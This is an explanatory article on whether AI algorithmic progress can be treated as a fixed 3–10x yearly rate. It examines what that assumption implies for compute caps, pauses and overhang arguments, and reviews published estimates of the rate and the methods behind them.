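# Whether algorithmic progress in AI can be treated as a fixed rate of 3–10x per year

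## What algorithmic progress is, and what it means to call it exogenous

Algorithmic progress in artificial intelligence is the fall over time in the amount of computation needed to train a system to a given level of ability. Developers build language models and most other current AI systems by running a training program, which adjusts a very large set of numbers (the model's parameters) until the model's outputs fit a body of data. The computation this takes is measured in FLOPs, or floating-point operations, each of which is a single arithmetic step such as a multiplication. A developer who wants a more capable model can pay for more operations, or can use better model designs, training procedures and data to get more capability from the same number of operations.

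Forecasters and people who design AI policy often assume that this progress is constant, so that the compute a given task requires falls by a factor of somewhere between 3 and 10 each year, whatever happens to the AI industry. This assumption matters most in arguments about limiting compute. AI chips are expensive, specialised and fairly easy to track, so several proposals would slow AI by limiting how many operations a developer may use. If the compute requirement keeps falling regardless of the limit, anyone can calculate in advance how quickly the limit will lose its effect. But if the fall depends on the compute that the limit takes away, the limit will stay effective for longer than that calculation predicts, perhaps by years.

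### Training compute, efficiency and effective compute

Training compute is the number of FLOP used to train a model. Suppose it takes 10^24 FLOP today to train a model that gets a particular score on an exam. If algorithmic progress is 3x per year, training a model to the same score takes a third as much compute next year, about 3.3 × 10^23 FLOP, and a ninth as much the year after.

Algorithmic efficiency, usually written A, is how many times less compute a task needs than it did with a chosen older method. If today's method is the baseline and efficiency grows 3x per year, A is 1 now, 3 in a year and 9 in two. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) uses the same measure, in which one algorithm is twice as good as another if it achieves the same benchmark result with half the compute.

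Effective compute is training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. If efficiency rises 3x in a year, a run of 10^24 FLOP next year has an effective compute of 3 × 10^24 FLOP, because this year's methods would need three times as many operations to do as well. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, points out that developers can use the gain to reach an existing capability with less compute or a higher one with the same compute. If developers also make their training runs 4 times larger, effective compute rises 12x. A legal limit on training compute does not limit algorithmic efficiency.

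Sources state rates as a yearly factor, a halving time, or a number of orders of magnitude (factors of ten) per year. For a yearly factor g, the halving time in months is 12 × ln 2 / ln g, and the number of orders of magnitude per year is the base-10 logarithm of g. A halving time of h months gives a yearly factor of 2^(12/h), so a requirement that halves every six months falls 4x a year.

| Yearly factor | Halving time | Orders of magnitude per year | A 10^24 FLOP task after 1 year | The same task after 5 years |
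|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3x | 7.6 months | 0.48 | 3.3 × 10^23 | 4.1 × 10^21 |
| 5x | 5.2 months | 0.70 | 2 × 10^23 | 3.2 × 10^20 |
| 10x | 3.6 months | 1.0 | 10^23 | 10^19 |

The range from 3x to 10x per year is wide, since its two ends differ by a factor of about 400 after five years. If a dangerous capability takes a thousand times more compute today than a law allows, algorithmic progress closes the gap in three years at 10x per year and in a little over six at 3x.

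Epoch AI prefers the term "software progress" because better training data may account for much of the gain, which would make "algorithmic" a misnomer. The older term, "algorithmic progress", is still the usual one, and it covers gains from data too.

The other complication is that efficiency can improve at different rates depending on whether developers are advancing the frontier, the highest capability yet reached, or catching up to a capability that already exists. Distillation, in which developers train a small model on the outputs of a larger one, shows the difference. Epoch AI explains that a developer whose largest run so far used 10^25 FLOP can use distillation to reproduce that model's abilities with less compute, but distillation does not help the developer surpass them with another 10^25 FLOP. Catch-up progress can therefore be faster than frontier progress. Part of the difference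 comes from accounting, since the usual count includes the small model's training compute but not the large model's.

### The size, the steadiness and the independence of the rate

Anyone who uses "3–10x per year" to forecast the effects of a cap is making three claims, any one of which can be false even if the other two are true.

There is a claim about size: the yearly factor lies between 3 and 10. Perhaps it is 1.5, or 30.

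A fixed rate means that the factor is about the same from one year to the next. If progress instead came from one new model design every third year, each bringing a 27-fold gain, it would still average 3x per year. That average would work well enough over a decade, but it would be a poor guide to a two-year pause, which could contain the whole jump or none of it.

Calling algorithmic progress exogenous also means claiming that the factor would stay the same if the industry spent half as much, or if a law forbade large training runs. A forecast of how a cap on training runs would affect progress depends on this claim, though a forecast of an unrestricted future does not.

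Steady algorithmic progress does not by itself show that progress is independent of compute, though people often treat it as if it did. If the industry has increased its compute by about the same factor every year, then anything that depends on compute will also have grown by about the same factor every year, and will appear to have a fixed rate when plotted against the date. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson et al., 2025) suggests that the efficiency trend may be regular because compute grew regularly, more than because new discoveries arrived steadily. The two explanations are hard to tell apart using past data because compute rose along with time.

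If the true factor is 2x, ordinary forecasts will miss, and forecasters can correct them as new models appear. A false belief that algorithmic progress is independent of compute is harder to detect, because it causes no forecast errors while compute keeps growing as before. The errors appear once somebody limits compute, which is the situation the forecast was meant to cover.

### Exogenous and endogenous technical change

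The vocabulary comes from economists, who faced the same problem in modelling growth. A quantity is exogenous to a model if the modeller sets it from outside, and endogenous if the model determines it. Robert Solow and Trevor Swan, working separately, published the standard exogenous account of economic growth in 1956. In their model, a country that saves and invests more becomes richer, but its long-run growth in income per head comes from technology, which improves at a rate that the modeller sets and nothing in the model's economy can change.

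From the mid-1980s a number of economists, notably Paul Romer, replaced the outside trend with research. In their models, people put effort into finding ideas, everyone can use an idea once it exists, and growth depends on how much research a society does. In 1995 Charles Jones proposed a version in which ideas can get harder to find as they accumulate, so constant research effort yields slower and slower growth, and steady growth requires an effort that keeps growing. The three models give different results if a government halves research effort and then lets it grow again from the lower level. With Solow's outside trend, technology carries on as before. In Romer's model, growth is permanently slower. In Jones's, growth slows for a while and then returns to its old rate, but the economy stays permanently behind where it would have been.

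Models of AI divide along the same line. Ho and colleagues represent algorithmic progress as a constant exponential trend in the calendar date, which is the fixed-rate assumption. This is defensible for their purpose of measuring past progress, but a formula whose only input is the date gives the same answer with or without a cap. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, follow Jones and make progress depend on the compute that goes into research. Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), a simulation of how AI automation would affect the economy, similarly makes progress depend on research spending. It allows for past discoveries to help researchers make the next ones ("standing on shoulders") or to hinder them by using up the easy ones ("fishing out").

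"Exogenous" describes a modeller's choice, and the same quantity can be exogenous in one model and endogenous in a larger one. The choice would be justified if algorithmic progress were in fact independent of the other variables in the model. Even if it isn't, an exogenous trend may be a good approximation for a two-year forecast with no change of policy, because the inputs to research will probably keep growing much as they have.

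### Two routes from compute to algorithmic progress

The literature describes two ways compute could affect algorithmic efficiency, and different kinds of restriction affect each.

Less obviously, algorithmic progress can also depend on the size of the training run. The compute-equivalent gain of a new method is the factor by which the older method's training compute would have to increase to match the new one. Gundlach and colleagues treat this gain as a function of compute rather than a fixed number, and call a method scale-dependent if its gain grows with the size of the run. Epoch AI describes the difference using a graph of capability against training compute. An ordinary improvement shifts the whole line sideways, while a scale-dependent one makes the line steeper, so its advantage grows with compute.

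A new method might improve efficiency by 2x in a training run of 10^22 FLOP, 4x at 10^23 and 8x at 10^24. If a laboratory adopts it and then increases its training compute tenfold each year, its efficiency relative to the old method will double each year, even though nobody has invented anything new. If the laboratory has to stop at 10^24, the gain stays at 8x, and if a law limits it to 10^22, the gain falls back to 2x. The main historical candidate for a change of this kind is the replacement of LSTMs, an older neural network design for text, by the transformer, the design behind today's language models.

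The other route is through experiments, because researchers have to test a new method before they can rely on it. These tests use compute of their own, separate from the final training run. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) notes that more compute lets researchers run more experiments to validate algorithmic ideas. Small experiments are not always enough. Epoch AI cites Alex Paino, who helped train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, as saying that many innovations look good at small scale but fail at large scale. Other ideas may work only with larger models. For example, training a model to reason at length would plausibly have been a waste of time with a model as small as GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model.

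The experiment route depends on both researchers and compute. Research effort means their combined input, after diminishing returns. The more easily researchers can substitute for compute, the less a chip shortage would slow progress. Whitfill and colleagues take one extreme, assuming for simplicity that experiment compute is the only input that matters. At the opposite extreme, if researchers needed hardly any compute to find new methods, restricting chips would barely affect this route.

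The two routes differ in timing. The size of a run immediately affects how much that run gains from a scale-dependent method, while a cut in experiments takes effect later, when the methods researchers would have found fail to arrive. The routes also overlap. A scale-dependent method may look unremarkable in a small test, so Gundlach and colleagues infer that limits on scale could keep researchers from discovering such methods as well as from benefiting from them. Most endogenous models nonetheless include only the experiment route. Whitfill and colleagues use a single efficiency multiplier for runs of every size, and *GATE* lists the same simplification among its limitations.

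### Run caps, hardware caps and growth freezes

Policies that limit compute fall into three broad types, and much confusion comes from arguing about one with evidence that concerns another.

A run cap limits the compute of any single training run. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a proposal from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, would prohibit runs above 10^24 FLOP, require approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24, and leave smaller runs unrestricted. A run cap blocks the larger runs in which scale-dependent methods help most, but by itself it does not stop a laboratory from buying more chips and running any number of experiments below the cap. Scher and colleagues expect algorithms to keep improving under their cap, so they add separate restrictions on research.

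A hardware cap limits the chips that an actor may use, measured in FLOP per second, whereas a run cap limits total operations. *GATE* puts Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, at around 10^15 FLOP per second, or roughly 3 × 10^22 FLOP in a year. Scher and colleagues would allow no more than 16 H100s or their equivalent outside monitored facilities. Running continuously for a year, 16 H100s perform about 5 × 10^23 FLOP, so a run of 10^24 FLOP would take them two years. A hardware cap therefore limits the size of runs indirectly, by how long developers are willing to wait, and it also limits experiments, which use the same chips.

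*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) uses "FLOP cap" to mean a limit on the total operations, including experiments, that an actor may use over a period, for example 10^21 FLOP per month. A laboratory could perform a thousand runs a month just under a run cap of 10^21 FLOP, but only about one such run under Barnett's cap.

A growth freeze stops total compute from increasing but leaves existing chips running. Lawmakers in the United States have proposed something close to one, mostly for reasons other than algorithmic progress. In March 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced a bill to pause new data centres until national safeguards for workers, consumers and the environment are in place. The Los Angeles Times' *Lawmakers push a bill to impose an AI data center moratorium* (2026) rated its chances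 in either chamber as poor. That November, leading and incoming House Democrats called for a national moratorium on new AI data centres, according to the Times Republican's *Some US House Dems urge a national moratorium* (2026). A pause in one country would not stop global compute from growing, because construction can continue elsewhere.

Even if a laboratory's stock of chips stopped growing, it could still enlarge its biggest training run by taking chips away from experiments or from serving users. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* describes a milder case, in which the stock grows more slowly than before. Training runs could then keep growing at their old pace for another year or two by using a rising share of the chips. During that time, scale-dependent methods would still gain from larger runs, but researchers would have less compute for finding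 new methods.

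## Finding the fixed rate inside arguments about caps and pauses

People who argue about compute limits seldom say that algorithms improve at a fixed rate. They usually assume it by using a number, such as a yearly factor in a formula or a percentage split between algorithms and compute. They take that number from years when nobody limited compute and apply it unchanged to the years after a limit begins. A reader can find the assumption by checking what value an argument gives to algorithmic progress once the cap or pause is in force, and where that value came from.

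### Caps that wear out

Suppose a law caps every training run at 10^24 FLOP, and a dangerous capability would take 10^27 FLOP with today's methods. Write K for that requirement, C for the cap and g for the yearly factor of algorithmic progress. After t years the requirement has fallen to K / g^t. It equals the cap when g^t = K / C, and taking logarithms of both sides gives the time the cap lasts:

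t = log(K / C) / log(g)

When K / C is 1,000, this gives the figures quoted earlier, about 6.3 years at 3x and 3 years at 10x. Making the cap ten times stricter adds 2.1 years at 3x but only one year at 10x.

The result depends heavily on g, even if g is constant. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* gives a headline figure of 60x a year for catch-up progress, but the median of its fitted slopes is 16x. Its author expects about 20x over the next year, with an 80% interval from 2x to 200x. The thousandfold gap closes in 2.3 years at 20x, ten years at 2x and sixteen months at 200x. Catch-up rates apply when somebody has already reached the capability, either before the law took effect or outside its jurisdiction; otherwise, the slower frontier rate applies.

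Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* finds the fixed rate in the treaty proposal by Scher and colleagues, who justify their restrictions on research by saying that the compute needed for a given capability falls 3x each year. They concede that banning research is "controversial and normally a bad idea". Forethought objects that the 3x figure comes from years when training runs were growing, so it includes gains that only larger runs deliver.

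Forethought uses estimates from Gundlach and colleagues to compare two scenarios for 2017 to 2025. With the actual growth in compute, efficiency rose about 21,400x, doubling roughly every 7 months. If training runs had stayed at 10^18 FLOP, it would have risen only 155x, doubling every 13 months. A thousandfold gap would close in a little under six years at the faster rate and almost eleven at the slower one. Forethought infers that a cap on training runs would stay effective for longer than its designers expect, and that they have less need to ban research.

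The 13-month figure is shaky, though, for reasons Forethought acknowledges. It would be different at another scale. Nearly all of the 155x comes from the switch from LSTMs to transformers, without which progress at 10^18 FLOP would have been far slower. The estimates also concern pretraining loss, the error a model makes in predicting text. Nobody has a comparable measurement for the later stages of training, which account for much of what recent models can do. Forethought thinks those stages probably depend on scale too, but calls the matter deeply uncertain.

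If the rate is endogenous, dividing by log(g) no longer works, because it requires g to be the same every year. The yearly gains have to be added up until they reach the gap. Suppose efficiency rises 3x in the first year of a cap, and each later gain, in orders of magnitude, is 15% smaller than the one before it. The yearly factors then run 3x, 2.5x, 2.2x and so on, and the thousandfold gap takes about 17.6 years to close. If each gain is 20% smaller than the last, the total levels off near 240x and the gap never closes. Nobody has measured a decline of 15% or 20%, but a modest decline like these changes the time to close the gap by more than the difference between 3x and 10x does.

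### Whether a pause would only double the wait

On the online forum LessWrong, AI alignment researcher John Wentworth made a related argument about pauses while commenting on a study of about a hundred image-recognition models. The study attributed roughly 45% of the field's progress to more compute, 45% to better algorithms and 10% to more data.

Wentworth concluded from this that algorithms contribute about as much to progress as compute does, and more on harder tasks. Nearly all proposals for a pause, he argued, would stop only very large training runs. Researchers need a lot of compute to find better algorithms, but they spend it on many small runs, which such a pause would allow. A pause would therefore remove the progress that comes from larger runs and barely affect the rest. By his reasoning, even an indefinite ban on runs above the current size would at most about double the time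 to advanced AI, and would probably add less than that. A realistic pause would delay it by years at best.

Gwern Branwen, a writer known for his essays on AI scaling, replied that the study could not support this. It compares models from different years and estimates how much compute the older methods would have needed to match the newer ones. That helps forecasters, but it does not show what would happen if compute stopped growing, because the newer methods came from experiments that used compute. Counting only the compute in the finished models gives a lower bound on the compute that the progress required. To illustrate how algorithmic progress depends on compute, he pointed out that shortcut connections, which make very deep networks trainable, existed in some form by 1989, but nobody could make much use of them until there was enough compute to find out which ideas worked.

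Wentworth answered that Gwern was attacking a different policy. Under a pause on large runs, chips would keep getting cheaper and researchers would keep experimenting. Gwern's objection would apply only if progress depended on runs of unprecedented size, which Wentworth thought was clearly false of everyday research. Researchers improving the transformer mostly run small experiments and extrapolate, as did those who worked out the Chinchilla scaling laws (rules for balancing a model's size against its training data), so they know roughly how a large run will perform before they start it. Another participant agreed only in part, saying that some techniques seem to work much better above a certain scale, and that frontier runs have grown so quickly that a comparatively small experiment can still use a tremendous amount of compute.

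Much of this disagreement is about what "pause" means. If total compute stops growing, Gwern's objection applies to Wentworth's assumption that algorithmic progress would continue unchanged. If a rule limits only the size of runs, Wentworth has a good answer about experiments but a weaker one about scale-dependent methods, since researchers may know such a method and still be unable to benefit from it.

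We can check "about double" with logarithms, because the growth rates of training compute and algorithmic efficiency, measured in orders of magnitude, add up to the growth rate of effective compute. If algorithms improve 3x a year and the compute of the largest runs grows about 4.5x, they contribute 0.48 and 0.65 orders of magnitude, for a total of 1.13. If compute then stops growing and algorithms keep improving at the same rate, effective compute grows at 42% of its old rate, and the wait becomes 2.4 times as long. If half of algorithmic progress also depends on growing hardware, the rate falls to 21% and the wait becomes 4.7 times as long. A capability four orders of magnitude of effective compute away would arrive in 3.5 years with no pause, in 8.4 years if algorithms are unaffected, and in almost 17 if half their progress stops.

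More generally, let a and c be the yearly growth of algorithmic efficiency and of training compute in orders of magnitude, and let d be the share of algorithmic progress that depends on growing compute. The fraction of the old speed that survives a freeze is a(1 − d) / (a + c). A fixed rate amounts to setting d to zero. With compute growing 4.5x before the freeze, the formula gives:

| Algorithmic progress before the freeze | Speed left if d = 0 | Wait multiplied by | Speed left if d = 0.5 | Wait multiplied by |
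|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3x per year | 42% | 2.4 | 21% | 4.7 |
| 5x per year | 52% | 1.9 | 26% | 3.9 |
| 10x per year | 60% | 1.7 | 30% | 3.3 |

Estimates of software's share of AI progress are roughly in line with the d = 0 column. *Recent and forecasted rates of software and hardware*, a LessWrong post, collects figures of 35%, about 50% and 55%. The 55% figure goes with algorithmic progress of 6.3x a year, which matches the formula if compute grows 4.5x a year. With d at zero, these shares imply a wait 1.8 to 2.9 times as long as before, so Wentworth's "double" is a fair reading of them. But d can't be inferred from the shares, and raising it from zero to a half doubles the wait whatever the share.

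Whitfill and colleagues leave researchers out of their main model, which in effect sets d to one. In that model, the yearly factor falls towards 1 if experiment compute stops growing. They describe leaving researchers out as contestable, and they sketch a version that includes researchers' labour, in which a growing workforce keeps some progress going when compute stops growing.

Adding logarithms also assumes that better algorithms can fully replace missing compute. The image-recognition study made the same assumption, but one of its researchers said the data could not confirm it because developers rarely train models with unusual mixtures of compute and algorithms. He warned against applying the study's model to such mixtures. A long pause would produce one, because developers would be running a later year's algorithms on an earlier year's compute.

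### Overhang

Opponents of a pause often argue that progress would build up during it and then arrive all at once. An overhang here is the gap between what developers could train and what a rule allows them to train.

Nora Belrose makes this case in terms of hardware in *AI pause will likely backfire* (2023). She argues that governments would probably exempt chip research from a pause because so many other industries use the same chips. Computing power per dollar would then keep doubling every 2.5 years, as it did between 2006 and 2021, and would be 16x higher after ten years and 256x higher after twenty. If governments lifted the pause all at once, developers could put the whole improvement into their next models. Capabilities would jump, and researchers would lose the chance to find and fix problems in a series of slightly stronger systems. She doubts that lifting the pause gradually would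 fully solve this, and expects governments to lift it hastily anyway.

Scott Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought*, also considers algorithms. He writes that a pause might slow algorithmic progress "very slightly", because researchers would have fewer big models on which to test new methods. He gives no estimate, but "very slightly" assumes that algorithms keep improving at close to their usual rate, and most of the overhang depends on that assumption. Over a three-year pause, hardware improves by 2.3x on Belrose's trend, while algorithms improving at 3x a year gain 27x. Together they allow a jump of about 62x in effective compute. If algorithmic progress runs at half speed during the pause, the jump is about 12x. If algorithmic research stops as well, only the 2.3x from hardware remains.

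Some estimates of the hardware part are much larger. A commenter on *Against argument from overhang risk* expected a billion dollars to buy 64x as much compute after three years. He assumed three new generations of Nvidia graphics cards in that time, each with the fourfold gain in inference speed (how fast a card runs a finished model) that he gave for one earlier pair. Both the pace of releases and the size of each gain are generous assumptions. His other point is stronger. A pause would most likely cap only the largest runs, and hobbyists working with small models produce much of the progress in running models cheaply, so a good deal of research would continue.

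The post, written in August 2023, distinguishes the claim that a pause does net harm because of the overhang from the claim that it helps less than a simple estimate suggests. People tend to confuse the two. The numbers above better support the second claim. If effective compute normally grows 13.5x a year, it grows about 2,460x in three years without a pause. A 62x jump at the end of the pause still leaves developers well behind where they would have been, unless they also spend far more on the first run after it. To show net harm, Belrose would have to show that the suddenness of the jump does more harm than the delay does good.

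AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* gives the best short reply. If a limit is stable and developers cannot evade it, an overhang does not matter, because they cannot act on it while the limit stands. The danger comes from limits that developers can evade or that end abruptly. *Are there examples of overhang for other technologies* looks for cases where progress leapt forward after an interruption and finds few. Land speed records showed a partial and short-lived catch-up, and the United States navy between the world wars may have shown something similar, though the other great powers' navies did not. These cases are only loosely comparable with AI, because people put very little effort into a technology while work on it is stopped, so little progress accumulates, whereas a cap on large AI runs would leave thousands of researchers at work.

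If algorithmic progress depends on compute, the overhang could be smaller or larger. Fewer experiments during a pause would leave fewer new methods to apply when it ends, but methods that work better at larger scale would add to the jump. The method in the earlier example gains 2x at 10^22 FLOP and 8x at 10^24. If a government raises its cap from 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP, training compute rises 100x and efficiency another 4x, so effective compute rises 400x. Treating algorithmic progress as independent of run size would omit the extra 4x.

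### The data-centre moratorium of 2026

All of these arguments reappeared in March 2026 in the debate over Senator Sanders's bill. The draft text of the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) covers sites that developers use to build or run AI models at scale, as well as any site that draws more than 20 megawatts and has the dense power supply or liquid cooling typical of AI hardware. The bill would bar companies from building new sites, upgrading existing ones, or exporting computing hardware for AI data centres to countries without comparable laws. The freeze would last until the required safeguards were law and Congress expressly ended it. The bill places no limit on any single training run.

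One participant in the LessWrong discussion of the announcement made the cap-erosion argument that algorithms would eventually improve until a single machine could do what now takes a data centre, so a ban on building would only slow the race. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, agreed that this would happen eventually, but asked how much algorithmic progress depends on growing hardware. His guess was around half, perhaps a bit more. If compute growth accounts for half of all progress and half of the remainder depends on it too, a quarter of the old speed is left. This is the same calculation that gave a fifth above, with a rounder figure for the algorithmic share. A run of the AI Futures Model, a forecasting simulation, made in reply to him gave a result close to his figure for a freeze starting in 2027. Another participant thought that stopping all processor production worldwide would stretch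 timelines by only 1.3x to 3x, while Habryka's guess implies a stretch of about 4x.

*Sanders's data center moratorium is risky strategy for AI* makes the opposing case that existing data centres would keep running, companies would move their money into research on the compute they already had, and even a full year's freeze might delay frontier AI by a matter of months. On the growth rates used above, the estimate of months is right whether or not algorithmic progress slows, so it is not evidence for a fixed rate. A one-year freeze that leaves algorithmic progress unchanged removes 0.65 of the usual 1.13 orders of magnitude, or about 7 months of normal progress. The loss rises to about 9.5 months if algorithmic progress halves, and to 12 months if all progress stops when the freeze begins. The assumption about algorithms matters far more when a freeze lasts for a decade.

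The claim that companies would put their money into better research deserves more weight. On this view, progress does depend on what companies spend, but limiting their chips speeds it up because researchers who cannot buy more find savings instead. DeepSeek, a Chinese company working under American export controls, is the usual example. According to Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, the final training run for DeepSeek-V3 took about 2.8 million chip-hours, against about 31 million on more powerful chips for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. But Epoch AI adds that the most useful of DeepSeek's innovations work best at scale. Scarcity can therefore push researchers towards efficiency, but a developer with a fixed stock of chips would get less from the methods they found than one that could buy more.

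A commenter on the same critique raised the overhang. Under this bill it would take an unusual form, because companies would still have to build data centres after the freeze ended, so compute would rise over the following years. But they could use new algorithms as soon as researchers found them, even during the freeze.

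## Choosing a starting rate: what has been measured and how steady it is

Every calculation about a cap or a pause needs a yearly factor for algorithmic progress. Published estimates run from about 1.7x to about 60x, and the uncertainty in each is often larger than the differences between them. Researchers have measured different kinds of progress, over different years, with methods that respond differently to sparse data. A reader who knows how an estimate was made can usually tell which questions it can be used to answer.

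### Two ways of measuring the rate

One method, which Epoch AI calls "lines on a graph", tracks the least training compute needed to reach a fixed level of capability. The researcher chooses a benchmark score and collects models that have a score, a release date and an estimate of training compute. The researcher keeps the first model to reach the chosen score and each later model that reached it with less compute than any before it. The researcher then plots these models' compute on a logarithmic scale against release date, and the slope of a straight line through the points gives the rate. If the compute required falls from 10^25 to 10^24 FLOP in nine months, the slope is 1.33 orders of magnitude per year, or about 22x.

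Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown published an early and much-cited estimate of algorithmic progress in 2020. They measured how much compute newer designs needed to match AlexNet, the best image-recognition network of 2012, on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, report that Hernandez and Brown rebuilt 15 open-source models with few adjustments and found a 44-fold fall in the compute required. That is a halving every 16 months between 2012 and 2019, or 1.7x per year.

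The other method fits a formula that relates capability to compute and date. In its simplest form the formula is

C = k × ln(F) + b

where C is a model's capability, F is its training compute, k is the capability gained from each proportional increase in compute, and b is the quality of the methods. If b rises by Δb in a year, developers can reach the same capability with exp(Δb / k) times less compute. The researcher estimates k by comparing models that used different amounts of compute, then looks at how b changed with the date. This uses all the models in the dataset, including those that never set a record for efficiency. The drawback is that the answer depends on the formula being right, and because k sits inside an exponent, a small error in k becomes a large error in the rate.

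Erdil and Besiroglu applied a more elaborate version of this method to ImageNet models released from 2012 onwards. They estimated that the compute requirement halved every nine months, with a 95% interval of about 3.6 to 25 months. This is about 2.5x per year, with an interval of 1.4x to 10x. They gave two reasons for finding faster progress than Hernandez and Brown. AlexNet's accuracy is an easy target, which makes algorithms look less important, as explained below. Rebuilding old models with modern software may also have made them more efficient than they originally were, hiding some of the improvement.

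Ho and colleagues did the same for language models in 2024. They started from a scaling law, an equation that predicts a model's pretraining loss from its size:

L = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

N is the number of parameters, D is the amount of training data, E is the error that remains however large N and D are, and A, B, α and β are constants. They then replaced N and D with "effective" values that grow exponentially with the date, as if later models had more parameters and data than they really did. The growth rate of effective data is β_year / β, where β_year measures how quickly the data term shrinks each year when D stays the same. The growth rate of effective parameters is calculated in the same way. Since training compute is roughly 6 × N × D, the two growth rates add up to the growth rate of effective compute.

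They fitted about 90 variants of this equation to a dataset of some 231 models and chose one that predicted held-out models well. It gave a halving time of about 8 months (95% interval roughly 5 to 14 months). That is a yearly factor of about 2.8x (1.8x to 5.3x), which people usually round to 3x. When Epoch AI later redid the calculation with updated data, the central estimate stayed the same but the interval widened to between 1.5x and 64x.

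### The current estimates

Models soon score close to 100% on a benchmark, so older benchmarks are of little use for measuring recent progress. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) deals with this by putting 38 benchmarks on one scale. It gives each model a capability and each benchmark a difficulty, and assumes that a model's score rises with its capability and is 50% when capability equals difficulty. It uses the values that best fit 1,324 scores from 179 models. GPT-4 is at 1.60 on the resulting scale and GPT-5 is at 2.65. Epoch AI publishes a rescaled and regularly updated version as the Epoch Capabilities Index.

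To turn this scale into a rate of algorithmic progress, they needed k. They estimated it from three generations of Meta's Llama models, with four models in each, because models within a generation share the same algorithms and data. The average k was 0.168. Among frontier models, excluding those they knew to be distilled, b rose by 0.297 a year, which gives algorithmic progress of exp(0.297 / 0.168), or about 6x, per year.

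Other reasonable choices gave very different estimates. Estimating k from only the Llama 2 models gives 4x per year, and using only Llama 3.1 gives 20x. Estimating k from every model with a known training compute gives 2.7x, though this attributes to compute some of the gains from better algorithms, since later models tend to have both more compute and better algorithms. A simple regression on compute and date gives 20x. The team also applied the lines-on-a-graph method to ten bands of capability and got a median of about 10x, with a range from 2x to 400x.

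MIRI's estimate, by Aaron Scher, uses compute estimates from Epoch AI and scores from the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks, for models released between March 2023 and September 2025. Scher drew a line for each score threshold of 5, 10, 15 points and so on. The twelve slopes range from 2x per year at 50 points to about 30,000x at 45, and their median is the 16x mentioned earlier. The headline 60x comes from a weighted mean of the logarithms of the slopes. He chose the weights by judgement and gave none to thresholds of 50 and above, where few models qualified.

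The weighted mean depends heavily on the 45-point threshold. The first model to reach it was Grok 3, a very large model from xAI, followed about a week later by Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Epoch AI estimates used much less compute. Leaving this threshold out lowers the weighted mean from 57x to about 25x but barely changes the median, so the median is the better summary of his data.

He also checked the trend against two Alibaba models. Qwen3-30B-A3B came out about seven and a half months after Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct. It is the better model and took about a tenth of the compute to train, which implies a rate of roughly 40x per year. But it reasons at length before answering, and writes so much more text that it costs more to run than the older model.

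*Price of Progress*, a 2025 study by Gundlach and others at MIT, measures the price of running a finished model. According to the passages MIRI quotes, the price of a given level of benchmark performance fell 5x to 10x per year. The study then compares only open models, to remove the effect of competition on prices, and divides out the effect of cheaper hardware. It attributes the remaining decline, about 3x per year, to algorithms.

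*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) compares this figure with Ho and colleagues' eight-month halving and a guess of about 4x per year by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic. All three imply a halving every six to eight months. But one concerns the compute needed to train a model to predict text, another concerns the cost of using a finished model, and the third is an executive's impression, so their agreement is weaker support for 3x than it first appears.

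Anson Ho, the first author of both the 2024 study and the *Rosetta Stone* paper, wrote in an Epoch AI newsletter that his best guess is around 10x per year once post-training is included, with an 80% interval from 2x to 50x. (Post-training is the further training that turns a text predictor into a useful assistant or a model that reasons at length.) He stressed that the evidence is poor and that his guess might change from day to day. He argues that different methods and individual examples all support a rate of "several times per year". For example, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b took about as much training compute as GPT-3 but does far better on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, which he reads as progress of 2x to 5x per year.

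| Source | What it measures | Period | Method | Yearly factor | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown | Matching AlexNet on ImageNet | 2012–2019 | Fixed threshold | 1.7x | – |
| Erdil and Besiroglu | ImageNet accuracy | From 2012 | Fitted formula | 2.5x | 1.4–10x (95%) |
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Text prediction, pre-training only | 2012–2023 | Fitted formula | 2.8x | 1.8–5.3x (95%) |
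| Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025 | Combined benchmarks, frontier models | From 2023 | Fitted formula | 6x | 1–50x (across model families) |
| The same | Combined benchmarks, any model | From 2023 | Fixed thresholds | 10x (median) | 2–400x (across thresholds) |
| MIRI | Ten-benchmark index, catch-up | 2023–2025 | Fixed thresholds | 16x (median), 57x (weighted mean) | 2–30,000x (across thresholds) |
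| *Price of Progress* | Cost of running a model | Published 2025 | Prices, less hardware gains | 3x | – |
| Anson Ho for Epoch AI | All training, including post-training | Recent | Judgement | 10x | 2–50x (80%) |

The ranges in the last column are not comparable. A 95% interval reflects the statistical uncertainty in one fit, while a range across thresholds shows how much the estimate changes with the choice of threshold. Epoch AI also lists an estimate of 3x by Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, with a 95% interval from 2x to 40x.

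### Why the estimates disagree

Part of the gap between 3x and 16x comes from the difference between frontier and catch-up progress. Catch-up progress is easier to measure because both the original model and the one that matches it with less compute exist. Measuring frontier progress requires a comparison with a model nobody built, such as one a team in 2012 could have trained with 2012 methods and much more compute, so researchers have to infer its performance from scaling laws.

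Developers who are catching up can use distillation, and they also know that the capability is achievable. But distillation may not account for much of the difference in these estimates. When Ho, Denain and colleagues put the known distilled models back into their data, their central estimate fell from 6x to 5x. They warned that developers often do not disclose distillation, so some models in the "undistilled" group may have been distilled.

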